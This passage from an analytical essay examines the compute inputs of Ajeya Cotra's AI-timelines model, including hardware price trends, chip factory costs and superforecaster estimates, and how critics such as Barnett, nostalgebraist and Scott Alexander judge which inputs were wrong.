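No one has yet shown that any of these technologies can make neural-network training cheaper than silicon does, let alone a hundred times cheaper. Without them, a ceiling between 1e22 and 1e23 fits the evidence better than 1e24. If one of them succeeds, 1e24 could be too low. Barnett's general complaint about the model is that Cotra enters her affordability forecasts as single numbers without any uncertainty. That complaint is especially strong for the ceiling, because the plausible values fall into two groups and 1e24 lies between them.

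### Factories and research budgets

Progress could also stop because chip factories become too expensive. The same industry commenter cited Rock's law, under which the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020, when the world economy produced about $85 trillion. If Rock's law holds and the economy doubles every 25 years, a single factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080, close to when Cotra's exponential reaches its ceiling. The commenter estimated that keeping factory spending at a constant share of the economy would require progress to slow about sixfold, lengthening the doubling time from 3.5 years to around 20.

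The date depends heavily on the growth rate. The commenter also cited a McKinsey estimate that factory costs rose by 13% a year from 2001 to 2014. At that rate, the crossing point moves past 2100. Another commenter made the more basic objection that the output of each factory has grown along with its cost, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. When the largest factories become unaffordable, companies could build smaller ones.

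The reply was that factories already aim for the size with the lowest cost per chip, and some of the equipment can't shrink. The machines that print the finest patterns, which cost about €150 million each in 2021, vaporise droplets of tin with a laser, and a machine whose laser is too weak can't make any chips. Manufacturers also learn how to improve their processes by running large factories, so less investment would mean slower learning. Rock's law is a poor guide to when progress will end, because chip prices already include the cost of the factories and have kept falling per operation. But it does give good reason to think that the price of computing depends on a growing market.

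That dependence was central to a debate among forecasters in 2025 and 2026 about what happens when spending on AI stops growing. One side expected FLOP per dollar to keep rising about 1.4-fold a year, doubling every two years, because the trend had outlasted many of the technologies behind it. The other side pointed out that past gains had required exponentially growing research budgets. If chip sales level off, research budgets will too, and improvement could drop to almost nothing. That drop might be delayed because research takes years to reach the market, so spending in the 2020s may still produce gains in the 2030s. It might also be delayed because sales of phones and other devices help fund work on better transistors.

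Lower profit margins would bring only a one-time gain, 2.5-fold if avoidable margins make up 60% of the cost of a training system.

Cotra's model has this problem but doesn't account for it. With her inputs, the cost of a training run reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP in the 2040s, and spending then grows only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. Yet computing keeps getting cheaper at nearly the old rate for another three decades. Other uses of chips might keep the market growing fast enough to pay for the improvements. If they don't, and FLOP per dollar rises by 20% a year from 2025 on, it would not reach 1e24 until about 2106, after the model's final year.

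## How much the forecast changes the predicted dates

If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows about 1,000-fold from 2025 to 2050. It grows 140-fold with Barnett's doubling time of 3.5 years, 70-fold with the 4.1 years that the superforecasters' medians imply, and 27,000-fold with the 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. The fastest rate produces almost 400 times as much growth as the slowest, but the predicted dates move by only about a decade because spending also grows and algorithms also improve in the model.

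### From halving times to years

It helps to count growth in doublings per year. If the price of computing halves every H years, spending doubles every S years and algorithmic progress halves the requirement every A years, then

doublings per year = 1/H + 1/S + 1/A

Cotra assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and spending every 2 years. With a middle value of 3 years for algorithms, growth totals 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.33 = 1.23 doublings a year, and hardware supplies a third of it. Spending reaches 1% of GDP in about 2042 and then grows by only 3% a year, or 0.04 doublings. This lowers the total to 0.78 doublings a year, of which hardware supplies just over half.

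The table shows how the dates for reaching two levels of compute change if only the halving time changes. At Cotra's rates, compute reaches the first level in 2040, before spending hits its limit, and the second in 2050.

| Halving time | Growth in FLOP per dollar, 2025–2050 | Shift of the 2040 date | Shift of the 2050 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 27,000-fold | 2 years earlier | 5 years earlier |
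| 2.5 years | 1,000-fold | none | none |
| 3.5 years | 140-fold | 1.5 years later | 4 years later |
| 4.1 years | 70-fold | 2 years later | 6 years later |

If the doubling time is 3.5 years, for example, hardware is 2.9 doublings behind the forecast by 2050, and closing that gap takes 4.3 years at the slower overall pace of progress. The starting price matters about as much. Cotra's 2022 revision of that price is equivalent to eight years of hardware progress, but it moves a predicted date of 2050 only about four years earlier, and a predicted date of 2040 two to three years earlier.

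Later dates are more sensitive to the forecast. Cotra limits the total gain from algorithms to between two and five orders of magnitude, depending on the hypothesis. If algorithmic progress halves the compute required every three years, it reaches a limit of three orders of magnitude in 2055. After that, 90% of the remaining growth comes from hardware, and progress that takes ten years at Cotra's rate takes 13 or 14 at Barnett's.

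The ceiling has almost no effect on the median date, which is about 2052 in the model's output. On the logistic curve, a dollar buys 7e20 FLOP in that year, less than a thousandth of the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling to 1e22, which is closer to what conventional chips can reach, would delay the median by less than two months, but it would reduce the probability of affording a transformative model by 2100 from 78% to around 66%.

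### Cotra's own range and the superforecasters' inputs

Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive assumptions, which gave median dates of about 2090 and 2040. The conservative run changed spending as well as hardware, starting at $300 million in 2025 instead of $1 billion. Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that under the conservative assumptions, developers are still well short of the compute required by the evolution hypothesis in 2100. For a predicted date near 2050, the halving times in the table above all give dates within 11 years of each other, so other inputs probably account for most of the 50 years between her two scenarios.

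The test that Hadshar describes has the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Each of the relevant questions was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. The institute put their answers into Cotra's model and kept her training requirement. The aggressive and conservative columns below combine the optimistic and pessimistic ends of their forecasts.

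| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar (Cotra 2025, others 2024) | 4e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Halving time of the price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run (same years) | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
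| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The superforecasters' medians move the date 40 years later, but five inputs changed at once, and Hadshar identifies spending growth as the biggest driver. In the table, a dollar in 2050 buys 8.5 times less computation on the superforecasters' path than on Cotra's, while the largest training run costs about $275 million on their path and about $500 billion on hers, roughly 1,800 times as much. Putting only their two hardware inputs into the simplified calculation above moves the median from 2052 to about 2057 or 2058. Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains could add another three years.

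In the aggressive column, computing starts out cheaper than in Cotra's forecast and its price falls almost as fast, so a dollar buys nearly three times as much computing in 2050 as on her curve. Algorithms also improve faster. The probability for 2050 is still only 32%, and spending is the only remaining input that could explain the shortfall.

Faster algorithmic progress has surprisingly little effect on the predicted dates. Cotra lengthened the halving times she found for narrow tasks because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI. When Hadshar made a similar adjustment to the superforecasters' halving time, raising it from 1.6 to 2.7 years, the results hardly changed. Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress probably explain this, because by 2050 both rates give more than two orders of magnitude of improvement, and even the slower one gives close to three.

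The evidence on hardware and spending gives little reason to prefer the later date. Some forecasters used outdated chip prices, and the forecast of $35 million for the largest training run of 2024 was already too low in 2023, when Epoch AI put the largest at $61 million. The 2090 date also doesn't match what the superforecasters themselves expected. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 in a survey after the tournament, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. They evidently rejected more of the model than its growth rates, though the survey's definition was also demanding, requiring a year in which world output grows by more than 15%.

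### Single numbers for uncertain inputs

Barnett objects that Cotra enters the price of computing, spending and algorithmic progress as single numbers, so the final result leaves out her uncertainty about them. He thinks a corrected forecast would be wider and later, and would return him to roughly the view he held before 2020, that advanced AI could take anywhere from 10 to 100 years. Cotra herself described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and she published a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own.

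Barnett concludes that the dates should be later because he forecasts slower hardware progress. Uncertainty about the halving time by itself widens the distribution in both directions, because a random draw can be shorter or longer than 2.5 years. One commenter on his post made this point and concluded that readers who accept the objection should raise their probability of transformative AI by 2030.

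How much wider would the distribution get? Cotra's probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 roughly fit a normal distribution of the requirement, on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. Suppose that halving times of 1.7 and 3.5 years mark the ends of an 80% range. Growth in FLOP per dollar by 2050 then has a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

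√(5² + 0.9²) = 5.08

Uncertainty about the hardware rate widens the distribution by less than 2%. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress widens it by about a quarter, if the 80% range runs from Cotra's slowest rate to a threefold gain every year with no limit on the total. That range has a standard deviation of 3.8 orders of magnitude by 2050. An early or late tail that held 10% of the probability would then hold about 15%. Barnett is right about the method, but his objection applies more strongly to the inputs he discusses less.

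Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same objection in 2022 but reached a much earlier date. In his best-guess version of the model, the price of computing halves every 2.8 years, slower than in Cotra's. That change alone would delay the median by one to two years. But he shortened the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, and assumed that a transformative model needs about a third of a human brain's computing power, whereas Cotra assumed ten times the brain's. He also cut the weight of the evolution hypothesis from 10% to 3%. His median was 2036, with a 10% chance by about 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052.

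Hobbhahn kept a single number for each growth rate and widened his personal forecast by hand. At the end of 2023 he wrote that his one argument for later dates, slower hardware progress, was probably wrong because he had relied on 32-bit speeds and ignored lower precision and tensor cores. By then his median forecast was 2030 or earlier.

Epoch AI built a similar model in 2023 that does use distributions. Each simulated run draws growth rates and limits for spending, hardware and algorithms, along with a training requirement, and finds the year in which the available compute exceeds that requirement. The price of computing starts at 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, which is Cotra's figure for 2025. Gains from specialised hardware, capped at 250-fold, are added on top of the general trend. The median date is 2029, and the 10th to 90th percentile range is 2025 to 2084. These results don't isolate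 the effect of using distributions, because the model also has faster growth rates and bases its training requirement on the scaling laws of language models instead of biology.

### Does the model restate Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model is mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law continues. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford any requirement, even one as large as the computation in all of evolution. To show this, he varied the total improvement in hardware and looked at the probability for 2100:

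| Total gain in FLOP per dollar since 2020 | Affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|
| none | 34% |
| 864-fold | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 78% |

The 864-fold gain is the 144-fold improvement from Cotra's appendix multiplied by a further 6. Each order of magnitude adds six or seven percentage points, which is about what one would expect when the requirement is spread so widely.

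These figures support the criticism for the end of the century. Cheaper computing accounts for 44 of the 78 percentage points, and without it the median date would fall after 2100. But the first 864-fold gain provides 18 of those 44 points and requires no exotic technology. It brings hardware to 8.6e19 FLOP per dollar, about a hundredth of the estimated limit for conventional chips at 16 bits. The probability is also still high, at 34%, if computers never get cheaper. That figure depends on algorithmic progress and on spending, which Cotra forecasts will grow about 2,000-fold by 2100.

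Moore's law matters much less for early dates. Between 2025 and 2030, hardware improvements increase FLOP per dollar by a factor of 4, which accounts for about two percentage points of the 8% probability for 2030.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. Given those assumptions, the model is still useful because it calculates when transformative AI becomes affordable, not just that it eventually will. Alexander adds that AI now seems on track to reach that point before Moore's law breaks down. This answers the criticism for the median, but not for the probabilities late in the century, which depend on how long the trend lasts.

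Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Alexander credits nostalgebraist with the complaint, made almost in passing, that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

### Which input was wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model with the measured rates since then, which he took from Epoch AI. Davidson's model adds the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research. Alexander applies the comparison to Cotra and concludes that she was close on spending and FLOP per dollar but far too low on algorithmic progress. The table gives each factor as a yearly multiple.

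| Factor | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.0 |
| All factors | 3.5 to 4.1 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.2 assumes that spending rises from $20 million to $1 billion over five years. Cotra thought $20 million was likely for the end of 2020. Alexander's own total for what Cotra and Davidson expected is 3.6, in line with the first column. He also points out that neither allowed for longer training runs, which get more computation out of the same chips.

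On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match the earliest one halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. A threefold gain per year means halving every 7.5 months. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve, so Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction.

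Correcting the inputs one at a time moves the median date by very different amounts. If FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, the median in the simplified calculation moves from 2052 to about 2051. Even if the price per FLOP halves every 1.7 years, the median moves only to about 2047. Using the measured rate of algorithmic progress, with no limit on the total gain, moves it to about 2037.

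Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's growth rates, but those rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a lower training requirement. Davidson had assumed that full automation of AI research would take 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and inferred that full automation would take around 2e32 FLOP.
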